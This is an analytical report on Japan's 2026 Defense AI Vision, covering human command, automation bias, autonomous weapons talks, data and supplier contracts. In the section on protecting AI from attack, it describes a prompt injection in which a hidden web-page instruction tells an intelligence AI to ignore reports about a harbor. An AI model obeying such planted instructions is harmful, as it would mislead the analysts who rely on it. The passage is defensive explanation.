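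Responsibility for "outcomes" also goes further than responsibility for making a decision properly. Suppose an officer follows every step of the procedure and approves an attack on a contact that the software has marked as hostile, and it turns out to be a fishing boat. The matter may end there if the officer is responsible only for the decision, but if people are responsible for the outcome, somebody has to answer for the crew's deaths.

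No report from that day identifies who would be held responsible. It could be the officer, the commander who allowed the software on that mission, the engineers who last retrained it or the official who accepted it from the supplier. Without a rule, blame may fall on the last person to press a button, because that person is the easiest to find. That would be unfair to an officer who had 20 seconds and no way to see why the software had marked the boat. The two halves of the pillar depend on each other because it makes little sense to hold people responsible for decisions they had no real chance to make.

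### Data as a source of strength

According to Jiji's summary, the guidelines would call for "turning data into power to defend the country". In 2024 the ministry had called data a strategic asset and planned catalogs, common formats and a shared cloud. It wanted everyone from policy planners to troops in the field to have the data they needed at the right time. It also said it would consider sharing data with other government agencies where that would improve the training data.

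Koizumi also seemed to shift the emphasis from looking after data to getting a military result from it. If the air force listed its radar recordings in a catalog that the navy could search, the ministry could count that as good asset management. But the recordings would add to military strength only if a naval headquarters could call up the tracks while the ships they show were still nearby.

VOV similarly described the aim as combining large amounts of data from satellites, radar, other sensors and drones so that commanders could decide quickly. It also reported that the Air SDF would start using AI in its automated warning and control system in March 2027 to detect and identify targets. It gave no source for the date and did not say whether the project depended on the new guidelines.

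Getting the services to share data is the harder problem. In May, the ruling party asked the ministry to consider giving one office clear authority over data, but no account of Koizumi's remarks mentions such an office.

### Rapid spread and greater safety

The ministry had tried to combine speed and caution before. In the 2024 basic policy, it encouraged staff to try AI outside the seven priority fields. It also reproduced a passage from the civilian guidelines on "agile governance", in which an organization quickly and repeatedly analyzes risks, sets goals, designs the system, uses it and evaluates the results, instead of fixing all its rules in advance.

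Koizumi appeared to add the rapid spread of AI as an aim in its own right. This is in tension with the ministry's 2024 warning against using AI for its own sake. An official told to spread AI quickly can show success by counting the units that have it, whether or not it solves a problem for them.

In March 2026, Koizumi had already told the ministry's leaders to give up the perfectionism of demanding 100 percent performance from unmanned assets at the start and to get them into units first, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense. Part of his argument was about safety. He said the SDF should value its members' lives more than any other organization in the world, and that machines could take risks in their place. Using drones can protect their operators, but it does not rule out attacks on the wrong boat.

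"Safety" could mean several things. Jiji wrote only of "enhanced safety". VOV mentioned strict control of security and less dependence on foreign technology, with a preference for Japanese products and selected ones from allies. Neither measure would prevent errors such as mistaking a ferry for a warship. Under the civilian principle of safety that the ministry adopted in 2024, a system must also be accurate and stay under human control where necessary. If Koizumi meant safety in that sense, the third pillar partly overlaps with the first.

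### Where speed could weaken human judgment

Still, the third pillar could conflict with the first even if every program works well. Suppose an officer on watch receives 20 alerts an hour and has three minutes to consider each. If the ministry installs two more programs that each produce 20 alerts an hour, the officer has one minute for each of the 60 alerts. A person still decides every case and is still responsible, but has a third of the time to think about each. The ministry could assign two more officers, but then the programs would require staff the SDF does not have.

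Training is another weak point. The ministry's AI courses reach only a few hundred people a year. Staff also learn about AI in other ways, but training good supervisors takes much longer than installing software, which can reach a thousand desks in a day. Frequent updates make this worse. An officer may have learned from experience that a program confuses tugboats with patrol boats, but an update may fix that error and introduce another.

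A reasonable counterargument is that people learn the limits of a program by using it, as the ministry itself planned to do with generative AI in 2024. If the forces hold a program back until it is nearly perfect, officers may first use it in a crisis. Early use in exercises and paperwork would let them practice rejecting bad advice when little is at stake.

Much therefore depends on which uses come first and who can stop them. In Jiji's English summary, the guidelines would call for "ensuring" that humans decide, but for "balancing" rapid spread and safety. Read literally, this makes human decision a fixed limit, and the ministry may trade speed against safety only within it. However, the wording of an English summary is weak evidence for this reading, and no report describes Koizumi ranking the pillars or explaining what to do when they conflict.

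### Why the guidelines came before the security documents

In October, Koizumi had linked the review to the revision of the three security documents. He was now promising its results about a month before the government expected to finish the documents.

The best-supported explanation is that the ministry put general aims in the guidelines and left the details for later. VOV's *Nhật Bản công bố "Tầm nhìn AI Quốc phòng"* reports that Koizumi said on 27 November that the ministry would urgently draw up an execution plan based on the three documents and start early on whatever it could do at once. The published guidelines leave budgets and dates to that plan, according to 日本時事新聞's *防衛省がAI活用の新指針、5原則の1番目は「判断と責任は人間」 完全自律型の致死性兵器は「開発の意図ない」* (2026). If so, the October promise still holds, but mainly for the execution plan. This explanation is weaker because Koizumi gave it only on publication day,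 and the reports of 15 November do not mention a later plan.

The ministry may also have known from the drafts what the security documents would say about AI. In September it said that its conclusions from the war with Iran would go into those documents, Jiji Press reported. This suggests agreement on a direction, though not necessarily on the wording or the funding. The two explanations are compatible, because it is easier to write general aims than a list of projects from an unfinished draft.

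Koizumi cited the speed of change in AI, which explains why the ministry would not wait until 2029 but not why it could not wait until January.

A more political explanation is that the ministry wanted to publish its position before the Cabinet approved the security documents and the government settled the budget. Officials would then find it awkward to depart from a policy the minister had just announced. The timing fits, but no known statement by Koizumi or his officials supports this explanation.

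The ministry must have been close to a final text on 15 November, because it published one 12 days later. It also had more than the security documents to build on, as 日本時事新聞 reported that the guidelines take account of the government's existing basic plan for AI.

### Guidelines, rules, vision or strategy

News outlets used different terms for the same document, which could have led readers to think that Japan was preparing several. UA.News' *Japan to introduce AI defense rules by end of November*, a Ukrainian summary of a Japan Times article, used "rules" in its headline and "guidelines" in its text. The news outlet Report used both "strategy" and "concept", and VOV called the document a plan. The Straits Times used "policy", "vision", "guidelines" and "plan" in a single article on 27 November.

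| Word | How well it fits |
|---|---|
| Vision | The official title |
| Guidelines | A fair description of a text meant to guide staff, but easy to confuse with the 2025 R&D guidelines |
| Rules | Too strong, because it suggests legal force or penalties that no report mentions |
| Strategy | Misleading, because the Cabinet-approved National Defense Strategy ranks above it |
| Plan | Easy to confuse with the later execution plan |

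The old policy also goes by different names. Japan's Ministry of Defense described it in a one-page summary as a "compass" for promoting AI, while Yamaguchi (2026) calls it the "Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy". An article about a new strategy replacing an old one may therefore be about the same two documents as an article about guidelines replacing a basic policy.

Koizumi said he was updating the basic policy of July 2024, which is a separate document from the R&D guidelines. The word "guidelines" causes the most serious confusion, because a supplier could conclude that he was replacing the reviews of AI weapons research. The Japanese press has the same problem. In June 2025 Jiji Press used the word *shishin*, meaning guidelines, in its headline about the R&D guidelines, and 日本時事新聞 used the same word for the Defense AI Vision. Nakatani also named the basic policy and the R&D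 guidelines separately when he announced the latter, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025* (2025). No account of Koizumi's Yokosuka remarks mentions a change to the R&D guidelines.

UA.News also turned the three pillars into three "principles". The published guidelines have five principles, which are a different list.

### What Koizumi did not disclose

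The reports of 15 November mention no draft, so outsiders could judge only the three pillars. The reports also mention no budget, and Koizumi does not seem to have specified the amounts that the ministry had left open in its August request.

Koizumi is not known to have said how binding the guidelines would be. If the minister orders the forces to follow them, soldiers must do so. If the ministry issues them only as advice, an officer who ignores them may face no consequences. The difference matters most for the first pillar, because a commander who is short of time has a reason to ignore advice.

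The reports also do not mention any consultation with parliament or the public. Members of parliament knew about the review because Koizumi had announced it in a parliamentary debate, and the ruling party had sent its requests in May. An opposition member or outside expert who first heard of the pillars on 15 November had no text to comment on and less than two weeks to respond.

The same accounts do not mention lethal autonomous weapons. The public had to wait for the text to learn whether the promise that humans would make the decisions covered every choice of target.

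## The text of 27 November: human command and autonomous weapons

The ministry gave the Defense AI Vision the subtitle 変わる戦い、変わらぬ使命, roughly "changing battles, unchanging mission". 日本時事新聞 reported that the ministry presented the document as a continuation of the 2024 basic policy and kept that policy's ideas on human involvement, data, staff and responsible use. But the ministry also set the larger goal of changing how the forces use their strength, rather than adding AI to one task at a time.

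At a press conference that day, Koizumi said AI had developed at unprecedented speed since the basic policy came out, according to VOV. He wanted AI and data to extend human intelligence and the units' ability to act. The ministry wrote in the document that AI used to answer set questions, but that AI agents now carry out a series of steps across several systems and "physical AI" helps robots perceive and act in the real world. A rule that people must check AI's answers is hard to apply to software that takes several steps before anyone reviews them.

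### Three shifts and five principles

The ministry summed up its goals as three shifts:

- Information leads quickly to judgment and action.
- People command and bear responsibility.
- The ministry chooses its own AI and keeps improving it.

Chapter 2 contains five principles for every use of AI:

1. People hold judgment and responsibility.
2. The ministry uses AI responsibly, in line with laws and rules.
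3. AI is safe, reliable, transparent and accountable.
4. The ministry secures the ability to use the technology and data it needs, continuously and independently.
5. Projects start from the mission, and the ministry introduces and improves AI quickly.

Chapter 3 covers the work that AI should change, and Chapter 4 covers data. Later chapters deal with outside technology and purchasing, and Chapter 8 covers the officials in charge and the execution plan.

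The revised guidelines only partly match the three pillars that Koizumi promised on 15 November. The pillar on human decisions became both a shift and principle 1. Turning data into strength became an aim of the whole document, and Koizumi used almost the same phrase again on 27 November. The promise to balance rapid spread with safety is less clearly reflected. Safety is in principle 3 and speed in principle 5, and press accounts of the text mention no rule for when they conflict. The ministry also devoted a shift and a principle to independence from suppliers, which was not among the pillars.

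Koizumi had said in his announcement that people would bear responsibility for the "outcomes" of using AI, according to Jiji Press. Principle 1, as the press has quoted it, gives people "final command and responsibility" but does not specify what they are responsible for.

Principle 3 addresses a gap in the 2025 R&D guidelines, which do not specify whether a retrained model needs another review. The ministry now accepts that an AI system's performance changes after the forces start using it. It wants each system tested before use, monitored during use, reassessed regularly and checked at every update. If an update makes the software worse, units should be able to return to the previous version, whose faults their officers already know.

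The ministry also wants people to be able to trace which data and processing influenced a decision, as far as is technically possible and reasonable. It is not yet clear who would carry out the checks, or whether a weapon would need another legal review after a serious change.

### Is the new wording stronger?

In an article carried by The Straits Times, Kyodo News considered the new wording, "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", tougher than the older "human involvement must be ensured". *Japón ampliará el uso militar de la IA* (2026), an article in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, also described the language as tougher than before.

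Kyodo's translation makes the old rule look firmer than the Japanese original, which only asked users to bear the need in mind. In the new text the ministry undertakes to ensure that people can intervene. A comparison of the duties in the two documents, as Japan's Ministry of Defense wrote them in 2024 and as 日本時事新聞 reported them in 2026, gives a more mixed picture:

| Duty | 2024 basic policy | Defense AI Vision |
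|---|---|---|
| Use AI to support human judgment | Yes | Yes, with people taking the lead in decisions |
| Hold final command and responsibility | Not stated as a duty | Yes |
| Set the AI's purpose | People identify the problem and decide how to use AI | Yes |
| Limit the AI's authority | No | Yes |
| Supervise the AI in use | Monitoring "as necessary", in an extract from civilian guidelines | Yes, according to the use and the risk |
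| Be able to intervene | Human control "as necessary", in the same extract | Yes, when necessary |
| Prevent automation bias | "Necessary measures", in the same extract | Training, and checks against other information |

The limit on authority is the clearest addition. It matters a great deal for AI agents, though hardly at all for a program that labels photographs. If an agent tracks ships for a naval headquarters, for example, someone now has to decide beforehand whether it may send a warning, redirect a scouting drone or change a patrol vessel's orders without asking. The headquarters might allow the first two and forbid the third.

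The statement about final responsibility adds less than its prominence suggests. A program cannot hold a rank or stand trial, so people would have remained responsible anyway. The principle leaves open the practical question of which people are responsible.

Some of the other duties resemble those that the 2025 R&D guidelines already set for designers of new equipment, so principle 1 changes little for a missile in development. Principle 1 matters more for ready-made software that the ministry buys and for systems already in service.

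The new wording may give machines more freedom in one respect. The ministry wants people to set the AI's purpose and authority, supervise it and step in when necessary, rather than merely check what it produces. This could mean that officers take on these duties while still checking each result, or that they no longer have to approve each action as long as they have set the limits and can stop the machine.

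The earlier example of a missile battery on a remote island shows the difference. If an officer approves every launch, the battery satisfies either reading. If the software launches by itself while an officer watches, the officer can supervise and intervene, but it is debatable who decided to fire. If an officer marks out an area of sea at dawn and nobody watches the battery until dusk, the arrangement fails because there is no supervision. The new text is stronger on this point, since the 2024 wording did not clearly rule out such an arrangement. But the new text is also harder to read as requiring human approval of each attack, which is how the ministry official Tomida had understood the 2024 wording.

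Kyodo is therefore right that the ministry has given people more duties and defined them more clearly. Whether people will make more of the decisions in practice depends on what counts as a decision and who judges whether intervention is "necessary". 日本時事新聞 expected the execution plan to show in which missions, and at which stages, people will supervise and intervene. The newspaper supported the general direction, which it thought made sense for a country whose forces are shrinking.

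### What commanders will see

The ministry was most emphatic about command and control, writing that it was not aiming for a system in which AI makes the judgments. AI should organize important information and narrow down the options, so that commanders have less to do and can decide sooner. In intelligence work, AI should sort and compare large amounts of material and pick out what people need to see, and people should make the final judgment about an opponent's intentions.

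This limits software of the kind the ministry's science board described in April, which uses models to estimate what the enemy intends. Such a model could still produce an estimate, but an officer would have to judge whether to believe it.

However, narrowing the options also influences the decision. If there are twelve reasonable ways to respond to a group of ships and the software shows the commander three, the commander can choose freely among those three but may never learn of the other nine. Principle 1 protects the final choice better than it protects the selection of options the commander sees.

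The ministry partly addresses this by saying that commanders should be able to learn, as far as possible, a proposal's assumptions, the information it uses, its degree of certainty and its limits. For example, if the software excluded a possible response because it assumed that a port was closed, a commander who sees that assumption can ask whether the port has reopened.

### Sixty alerts an hour

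Automation bias is easiest to understand through the workload. The officer on watch in the earlier example again receives 60 alerts an hour, this time about boats around a group of islands. A proper check takes three minutes, because the officer must look at the radar track, compare it with other reports and perhaps ask a patrol aircraft for a photograph. The headquarters therefore needs three officers at a time, or nine a day in eight-hour shifts, plus cover for illness and leave.

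An officer working alone has time for only 20 proper checks an hour. If the software is wrong about three of the 60 alerts, an officer who properly checks 20 at random will find one of the mistakes on average, and in more than a quarter of such hours will find none. After a few weeks, even a diligent officer may naturally conclude that the software is reliable and check less. Better software makes this problem worse in one way, because if only one alert in 60 is wrong, the officer will usually check for an hour and find no mistakes.

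Even three officers who checked all 60 alerts would miss a dangerous boat that the software had overlooked, unless one of them also watched the rest of the sea.

One of the ministry's remedies is to train both the users of AI and their supervisors not to accept its proposals uncritically. Research suggests that ordinary training is not enough. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of earlier experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that both experts and beginners are prone to automation bias, and that training or instructions do not prevent it.

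A more demanding kind of training has shown better results. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with software that diagnosed faults. People who had seen the software fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. This was a small laboratory experiment without the pressure of an attack, but the forces could easily copy the method. If they planted false targets in exercises to test officers, they could also show the officers afterwards which false targets they had approved.

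The ministry also wants people to compare AI proposals with other information and with their own expertise. This works best when the other information is independent. If the software classified a boat as hostile because of a faulty radar track, checking the same track again will not reveal the error, but a new photograph might. However, getting the photograph takes three minutes, which the officer does not have.

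Showing the grounds for a proposal could save some of that time, but Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The ministry's plan to show a proposal's limits as well as its basis is therefore sensible. A note that the software has seen few boats of this type at night gives the officer a reason to doubt the proposal. A certainty figure helps less, because if all 60 alerts are labelled 95 percent certain, the officer knows that about three are wrong but not which ones.

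The most useful part of the text for this officer may be the phrase about supervising AI according to its use and risk. If 12 of the 60 alerts could lead to the use of weapons, the officer can spend three minutes checking each of those and 30 seconds on each of the others. One person can manage this, provided the alerts are spread evenly and somebody has correctly identified the dangerous ones. In an attack, though, ten dangerous alerts might arrive within five minutes and require half an hour of checking.

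Press accounts of the text mention no minimum time for a decision and no limit on the number of alerts per officer. The ministry would need some limit of this kind for principle 1 to hold under pressure. Jiji Press reported in September that the forces want to match American speed, and cutting back on checks is an obvious way to save time.

### Humanitarian law

Principle 2 requires the ministry to comply with international and domestic law, particularly humanitarian law, at every stage from research to operations. In 2024 the ministry had promised legal checks only for research and introduction. Its AI policy now explicitly covers operations too, but soldiers have no new legal duty because the law already applied to operations.

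This matters because an attack can become unlawful after it is authorized. Suppose an officer authorizes an uncrewed system at dawn to attack a warship in a harbor, when the pier beside it is empty. By noon a ferry with 300 passengers has docked there. The attack would be illegal if the expected harm to those passengers were excessive in relation to the military advantage. Either the system has to detect the change and not attack, or a person has to notice it and call off the attack. Supervision under principle 1 is therefore one way to meet principle 2.

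The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a related concern that autonomous weapons can be "unpredictable", unlike a bullet on a predictable path, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). An officer who cannot predict what a weapon will do in the harbor can hardly judge beforehand how many civilians it may harm.

### The sentence on autonomous weapons

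Under the same principle, the ministry wrote that Japan "has stated" that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons beyond human involvement. This is the position it repeated in 2024, and the new text adds no further limit. UA.News' *Japan publishes AI use rules for Self-Defense Forces*, a summary of a Japan Times article, describes weapons that operate "outside human control". The Japanese word, *kan'yo*, means only involvement, so "control" makes the promise sound stricter by suggesting the power to direct or stop a weapon.

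The sentence describes an intention, which can change, and it repeats Japan's earlier position without making a new commitment. The word "developing" does not cover buying a finished weapon from abroad. The government's fuller statement, as Jiji Press quoted it in 2025, adds that Japan will not research or develop equipment that the law does not allow it to use. This addition excludes only weapons that are illegal to use, and no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons.

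"Fully autonomous" excludes systems in which a person plays even a small part. It is unclear which systems count as "lethal". A drone that attacks an unoccupied radar station may kill nobody, but the same software could target a station with a crew inside.

The most important phrase is still "human involvement", which the ministry could have defined using principle 1. If involvement meant setting a weapon's purpose and authority, supervising it and being able to intervene, the promise would clearly cover a weapon that nobody could supervise or stop. Such a weapon would seem to violate principle 1 anyway. But the press accounts mention no definition linking the phrase to the principle, so a critic and a ministry official could still disagree about whether the promise covers a given weapon.

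Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. The ministry said it would consider fallback methods for continuing unmanned missions when communications fail. This is harmless for a drone that takes photographs, but if an armed drone continues its mission, nobody can intervene until contact returns. The ministry could require the drone to hold fire until then, or it could treat the limits that an officer set before takeoff as sufficient. The second option would be more useful against an enemy with good jammers, but it would also come closer to the weapons that Japan says it does not intend to develop.

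### Japan in the UN talks

The weapons talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

Japan has long objected to the weapons but has also resisted negotiations on a treaty against them. In December 2021 it opposed starting talks on a binding agreement, as did the United States, Russia, Israel, South Korea, India and Australia, according to The Japan Times' *Japan and U.S. block advancement in U.N. talks on autonomous weapons* (2021). The newspaper listed faster reactions and less danger to troops among the weapons' expected military advantages. In the Defense AI Vision, the ministry seeks the same two benefits from AI.

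In May 2024 Japan submitted a paper to the UN calling for a "human-centric" approach. Japan argued that no country should be allowed to have fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan takes stand against fully autonomous lethal weapons, submits policy to UN*. Japan has since stressed that the talks must weigh security as well as humanitarian concerns. In a working paper, Japan (2025) praised the convention for considering both, and in February 2026 Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked states to examine the benefits of military AI together with the risks. The Defense Ministry used much the same language in principle 2, where it repeated its 2024 promise to contribute "actively and constructively" to international rules.

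Meanwhile, support for a treaty was growing. By March 2026, 70 states wanted to start negotiations, according to Soka Gakkai International (SGI 2026). SGI, a Buddhist organization with roots in Japan, called for early regulation. Pressure for binding rules therefore existed within Japanese civil society before the ministry revised its policy.

The expert group finished three years of work on 4 September 2026 and adopted a report by consensus. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the results a few days later, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, confirms that humanitarian law applies, and requires human judgment and control. It also sets out measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. States agreed to these elements "without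 prejudging" whether they would go into a treaty or a voluntary document.

By then it was uncontroversial that people stay responsible. The March draft already stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines, according to *Box V* (2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban. States disagreed over how far they had to specify human control. Russia told the meeting that each state should choose its own forms of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had pushed through major changes at the last minute, including deleting important paragraphs.

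According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026), one of the deleted passages would have required a person to verify military targets identified by AI before a strike, and the United States and Russia had it removed. Japan's principle 1 similarly requires users to compare AI proposals with other information, but this is a general instruction about using AI and does not specifically require anyone to verify a target before firing.

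Japan welcomed the September report. Ambassador Tomiko Ichikawa called it a "remarkable outcome" and said states should work towards "rules that can command consensus" (Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament, *Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, 2026). She wanted the talks to stay within the convention because the major military powers belong to it. The statement did not call for a binding treaty.

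A good argument for this approach is that a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would not limit the weapons Japan is most worried about. But if every state must consent to every rule, the least willing state decides how strict the rules can be. Austria told the September meeting that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve the remaining issues.

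The November review conference went much as Austria had feared. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord, binding or not, by 2028.

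RBC-Ukraine, summarizing a report in The Guardian, listed Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. Some delegates thought existing humanitarian law was enough. The summary is second-hand evidence of what Japan said in private, but it fits Ichikawa's statement and Japan's position in 2021.

Reactions to the outcome were divided. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

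The ICRC had wanted states to draft binding rules within a year, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). It also wants a ban on using autonomous weapons against people and a rule restricting their use to military objectives. The ban would go well beyond Japan's own promise. If an officer sends a machine to hunt enemy soldiers in a given valley, there is some human involvement, so the ministry could argue that its promise allows this. The ICRC's ban would forbid the machine to choose a soldier as its target.

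The ministry published the Defense AI Vision six days after the conference. The 2025 R&D guidelines left room for ideas from the international talks. Japan could adopt some from the September report without waiting for 2028, such as its description of an autonomous weapon and its requirement for human judgment and control.

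## The text of 27 November: uses, data, suppliers and responsibility for results

The Defense AI Vision lists seven areas of work for AI, as the 2024 policy did, but the two lists differ. The table compares them, using the Defense Ministry's one-page summary of the 2024 policy and the account of the new text in 日本時事新聞.

| 2024 field | Area in the Defense AI Vision |
|---|---|
| Target detection and identification; information gathering and analysis | Information analysis: sort radar tracks, satellite images, radio signals and public sources together, and pick out changes at once |
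| Command and control | The same, with simulations to support the commander's judgment |
| Unmanned assets | Drones and robots that keep members of the forces out of dangerous places |
| Cybersecurity | AI for defending networks, and protection of the AI itself |
| Logistics | Forecasts of demand for supplies, repairs and transport |
| Office work | Drafting, translation and answering inquiries |
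| None | Education and training; coordination in several languages on international missions |

Merging the two intelligence fields makes technical sense, because a radar track is more informative when combined with a satellite image of the same area of sea. The merger also removes the word "target" from the headings, although the decision-support system planned for the JJOC, for example, is still meant to help select targets. The new heading does not make such software low risk, because the 2025 R&D guidelines classify a project by its effect on weapons.

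The ministry was already paying for AI in teaching in fiscal 2026, so education is less of an addition than it appears. The international part covers work such as United Nations peace operations, where units from many countries share bases and roads. Translation software would be useful there, but a mistake could be dangerous, for example if Japanese engineers read that a road was clear of mines when the original said only half of it was.

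Adding AI agents and robots widens the scope more than the extra heading does. In office work, a 2024-style program could translate a letter from a foreign ministry. An agent could also find the relevant files, draft a reply and put it in an official's queue. For unmanned assets, the ministry used to ask for software that steers machines. Its starting point is now the danger to people, so the category covers robots that enter burning engine rooms as well as drones.

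The ministry is also more willing to let ordinary staff experiment. It wants people who know a job well to build and test simple apps and prototypes with generative AI. Someone will have to maintain these tools when the staff who built them move to other posts. The ministry will consider using AI even on highly sensitive information once safeguards are in place, whereas in 2024 it mainly warned about leaks. It also wants to stop people from avoiding AI because they don't know whether they may use it. A list of permitted tools and data would be the obvious solution, but press accounts of the text don't mention one.

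### One flow from information to action

The ministry wrote that it aims to connect the areas that use AI rather than increase their number, so that information, human judgment, action by units and logistics support follow one another without interruption. Koizumi had raised a similar idea in a video on 6 November, where he spoke of the "power to connect" and of true integration between the services, according to 世界日報 (2026), a Japanese daily. The ministry also wrote that it had in mind the "Data-Centric Warfare" of the US and other forces, a term close to the one the ruling party used in May.

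In a hypothetical case, an unidentified ship approaches a remote island. Analysts need five minutes to examine the radar track, the commander needs ten to decide, a unit needs five to launch a drone, and supply staff need ten to arrange fuel for a longer patrol. This work takes 30 minutes, but the response takes 90 because people spend the other hour retyping coordinates, waiting for calls and looking for the right file. A perfect analysis program would save five minutes at most. Better connections could save up to an hour without taking any time from the commander, which makes them the ministry's best way to respond faster without weakening human judgment.

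Connected programs also pass on their mistakes. If four programs each handle 95 percent of cases correctly and each relies on the one before, only about 81 percent of cases get through all four without an error, assuming that the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A person checking the output between two programs can catch mistakes, but this slows the process.

An outage would also spread further. The ministry said it would consider fallback methods for logistics and unmanned missions, for use when communications fail or AI is unavailable. At a supply depot, this might mean ordering parts by hand, which staff would have to practice occasionally to remember how.

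Existing projects do not follow the new design. Japan's Ministry of Defense submitted its fiscal 2027 budget request three months before the Defense AI Vision and sorted its AI projects by the seven old fields. Some items outside the AI heading come closer to the idea of a single flow, such as 11.2 billion yen for a tool that lets units share voice messages, positions and target information.

### What data the ministry holds

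The ministry kept its 2024 description of data as a strategic asset and added a blunter warning, that the forces cannot fight without data. Its top priority in the early phase is an inventory. For each set of data, the ministry wants to know:

- its name and contents;
- who is responsible for it;
- where it is stored;
- its security classification;
- how often it changes;
- the conditions for using it.

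The ministry had already planned in 2024 to list what data it had and where. It now makes the same task an urgent first step, which suggests that it had not got far.

The conditions of use may be the most valuable entry. An engineer who finds 50,000 sonar recordings in a catalog can't train a model on them if some came from a foreign navy that allowed Japan to use them only for exercises. Without that entry, the engineer might discover the restriction only after a year's work.

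The ministry also wants common specifications for exchanging data between organizations and systems, and it plans to draw on allied governments' standards and international ones. In 2024 it promised common formats but did not say whose standards they would follow. Small differences in how data is recorded can cause large errors. For example, one service might record times in Japanese time and another in universal time, which is nine hours behind. If a program merges the two records without converting them, a ship sailing at 20 knots will appear as two ships 180 nautical miles apart.

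Koizumi said at his press conference on 27 November that real integration was impossible unless the forces could use data quickly and accurately across the barriers between army, navy and air force, according to VOV.

### Protecting AI from attack

The ministry warned that AI "must not become a new vulnerability", according to ABC Color. The ministry intends to protect models, training data and the outside services connected to them as a whole, because an attacker will look for the weakest of the three.

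The text covers two kinds of attack. One is tampering with data, which the 2024 basic policy also covered. The other is steering an AI system through the information it consults, which has become a much bigger problem with generative AI and agents. For example, an enemy could hide an instruction on a public web page telling any AI that reads it to ignore reports about a certain harbor. An intelligence program that gathers public sources might follow the instruction, even though nobody had broken into the ministry's network or altered any files. To prevent this, the program has to treat everything it reads as evidence and never as instructions, which developers find hard to guarantee with language models. A cautious ministry would therefore also limit what the program may do after reading the page.

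This protection is in some tension with the data measures, because a good catalog that helps engineers find the most useful recordings would also help a spy. The fiscal 2027 request includes 90 million yen for guidelines on "zero trust", a method in which a network checks every request for access, even from users already inside it. That would reduce the damage if someone stole one officer's password.

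### Testing after the software is in use

The ministry uses the term "continuous assurance" for the checks under principle 3, from testing before use to going back to an earlier version. It already does something similar for computer security. For fiscal 2027 it requested 24.7 billion yen to manage security risks throughout the life of all its systems, including those in weapons.

For example, before accepting an update to a program that identifies ships in patrol photographs, engineers might test the old and new versions on the same 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show small boats at night.

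| Photographs identified correctly | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Small boats at night (100) | 90 | 70 |
| All others (900) | 864 | 891 |
| Total (1,000) | 954 | 961 |

The new version is better overall but much worse at night. A headquarters that tracks warships by day should install it, while a unit that watches for landings on remote islands should probably keep the old one. Checking every update therefore works only if someone has decided beforehand which mistakes matter most to each unit. The press accounts mention no thresholds.

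Going back to an earlier version can be difficult. The new version may have changed the format of the stored data, so that the old one can't read files saved since the update. It may also have closed a security hole that going back would reopen. If the program runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may have deleted the old version, which the ministry can prevent only through the contract.

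### What the ministry will ask of suppliers

Under the new text, the ministry must be able to decide for itself when to update, improve, stop or replace a system, including one it buys. It is to avoid excessive dependence on any technology, product or company. Before signing a contract, officials should check whether the ministry could move its data and specifications elsewhere when the contract ends. They should also compare total costs, including operation, updates, re-evaluation and the time people spend checking and correcting the software.

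Take an invented five-year contract for the ship-recognition program, with two bidders. All figures are in millions of yen.

| Cost over five years | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 400 | 900 |
| Operation and updates | 1,000 | 400 |
| Re-evaluation after updates | 200 | 100 |
| Staff time for checks and corrections | 180 | 90 |
| Total | 1,780 | 1,490 |

Company A would win on purchase price, at less than half of B's, but it costs about a fifth more over five years. Part of the extra cost is officers' time, because they spend twice as long correcting A's labels as B's. If A is a foreign company that bills in dollars, a weaker yen would widen the gap. Koizumi said on 1 December that the weak yen had sharply raised the cost of buying American arms, according to 联合早报's *日媒：日本未来五年军费拟调至略低于GDP3%*.

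The ministry may still choose A, perhaps because its program is ready now. The contract then has to cover problems that could arise later. If A announces in the second year that it will move all its customers to a new model on 1 April, the ministry needs the right to stay on the old one until it has finished its tests. If officers find in the third year that the program has started to label ferries as landing ships, they need to be able to switch it off that night, without asking A or bringing down the headquarters' other systems.

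The ministry wants to change suppliers in the fifth year, by which time its specialists have corrected the labels on two million photographs. If A owns those labels, or stores them in a format that only its own software can read, the next company has to start the labelling again. At 30 seconds a photograph, that would take nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight years for one full-time employee. If the labels were in a common format, the new company could start training at once. It would still have to train its own model, because a right to take out data and specifications does not necessarily include A's trained model.

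A right to leave a supplier is also of little use if nobody else makes the product. The budget request includes a planned scheme for startups, under which the ministry would hire several companies at once for the same task, compare them, and let units try their products while the companies improve them. This would help keep alternatives available.

The ministry also wants to use "forward deployed engineers", who work alongside the units and help them and the programmers understand each other. These engineers can quickly fix problems that might otherwise take months of correspondence. But if a supplier employs them, the arrangement could work against independence, because the people who understand the system best will leave with the supplier unless the ministry has its own staff learn from them.

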